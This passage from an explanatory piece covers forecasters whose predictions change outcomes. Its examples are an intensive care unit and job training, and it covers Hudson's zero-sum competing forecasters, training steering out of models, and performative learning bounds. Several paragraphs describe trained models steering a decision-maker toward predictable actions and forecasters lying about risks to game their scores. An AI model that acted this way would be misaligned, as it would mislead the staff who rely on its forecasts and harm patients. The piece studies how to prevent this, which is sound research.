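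(r − q)² − (p − q)².

The remaining uncertainty, q(1 − q), is part of both penalties, so it cancels when they are compared. Making the patient's outcome more predictable helps both forecasters equally and gives neither an advantage over the other.

Staff also need a rule for when the two forecasts disagree. For each action, they consider only the more favourable forecast, and they take the action that then looks best. Hudson calls such a rule *optimistic*. Without it, two forecasters could get stuck in a shared lie. If both claim that the risk with extra care is 95%, staff withhold the care, both are right about the 90% risk that follows, and both score zero. Under the optimistic rule, either one can end this by honestly reporting 20%. Staff then give the care, and the honest forecaster gains (0.95 − 0.2)², or about 0.56, while its rival loses the same amount. False optimism is also penalised.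 If a forecaster claimed a 10% risk without extra care, staff would withhold the care, and the forecaster would lose 0.64 to an honest rival when patients died.

Hudson's main theorem covers two or more forecasters that all know the true probabilities. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. Forecasts for the other actions are less reliable. If both forecasters wrongly put the risk without extra care at 60%, staff would still choose the extra care, and the error would not lower either forecaster's score. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring of this kind can achieve this result. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

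The list of actions has to be detailed, because a forecast can still influence any choice the list leaves open. Hudson gives the example of a diner asking for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A gloomy forecast for one restaurant could lead the diner to go there anyway and order something cheap. "Extra care" is also too vague, because it could mean one more nurse or a ventilator. Users can handle a long list by comparing one half of the options with the other and repeating the process on the half they prefer, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 treatment plans.

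Hudson tested the idea in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately rewarded models for steering the simulated decision-maker. Ordinary models became very accurate about the action taken, largely by steering the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results kept improving.

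Hudson then tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. One method removed the reward for steering, much as training on past events would. Another made two slightly different versions of the same model compete, which reduced steering faster and further. Competition between exact copies did no better than removing the reward alone. These results are encouraging, but the world was tiny and Hudson knew every true probability in it.

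The result depends heavily on the assumption that the forecasters know the same things. Suppose an informed forecaster competes with an ignorant one that always reports 50%, and staff withhold extra care to save resources whenever the two actions look equal. If the informed forecaster is honest, staff give the care and the forecaster gains 0.09. If it instead claims that the risk with care is 95%, the ignorant forecaster's 50% is the more favourable report for both actions, so staff see a tie and withhold the care. The informed forecaster then gains 0.16. The ignorant forecaster does worse when the outcome is more predictable, so the informed one again has an incentive to steer the decision.

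Two copies of one model would know the same things, but they might also always give the same report, in which case each would score zero whatever the report was. A forecaster that expected its copy to match it would expect to gain nothing from honesty. Hudson's theorem avoids this problem by treating the rival's report as fixed.

### Learning from patients the forecast has helped

All these methods need outcomes to learn from, and a useful forecaster keeps changing the outcomes. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a model trained on data from people who had reacted to its predictions. They derive a limit on how much worse the model could do on the wider population than on its training data. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with the share of people in the sample whose data changed in response to predictions,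 and a larger sample doesn't remove it if that share stays the same.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limit with German labour market records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had at least one change in their records two weeks later. Treating those changes as reactions to a model that assigns job training, they calculate with 95% confidence that the model's error on the population exceeds its training error by at most 0.30 on the logarithmic score. The changed records account for 0.29 of that and the limited sample for 0.01. A forecaster that always says 50% has an average penalty of 0.69, so a margin of 0.30 is wide, even though only 3% of people's records changed.

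The margin is a worst case, in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while everyone else defeats them, so the actual error may be much smaller. Rodemann and colleagues also had no records of real predictions, so they can't tell how many of the 1,816 changes were related to one. Their mathematics assumes that small changes to a model produce only small changes in the data, an assumption that fails at the intensive care unit's 70% threshold.

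Their advice still suits the unit. They recommend keeping the model that was fitted before anyone reacted to its predictions, and using later records to estimate how strongly people respond. The unit would keep reporting the untreated risk of 90% and use the new deaths to measure how well extra care works, instead of retraining the model to predict 20%.

The table compares the methods for the patients in this example. "Extra deaths" means deaths beyond those that would occur if staff acted on an honest forecast for every patient.

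| Method | Influence left in the score | Usefulness kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-forecast scoring, 1% hidden | None, unless another forecast reaches staff in the hidden cases | 99%, if staff need the risk without care | About 70 extra deaths per 10,000 patients |
| Grading in a sealed room | None through events outside the room, but the forecaster can still sway the operator | High for arguments and plans, low for forecasts that only time can test | No check against the patient's outcome |
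| Training on past events | None during training; behaviour with readers is untested | High while the records still fit current patients | Records age, and acting on forecasts alters new ones |
| Conditional forecasts, one forecaster | The forecaster can steer the choice of action | Full if it is honest, none for these patients if it steers | No deliberate loss of care, but a lie about the rejected action goes undetected |
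| Conditional forecasts, care withheld at random from 1% | None | 99%, with honest figures for both actions | About 70 extra deaths per 10,000 patients, and slow learning about the rare action |
| Conditional forecasts, two competing forecasters | None if both know the same things | Full for choosing the action, less for learning about the rejected one | A second, equally informed forecaster and a detailed list of actions |
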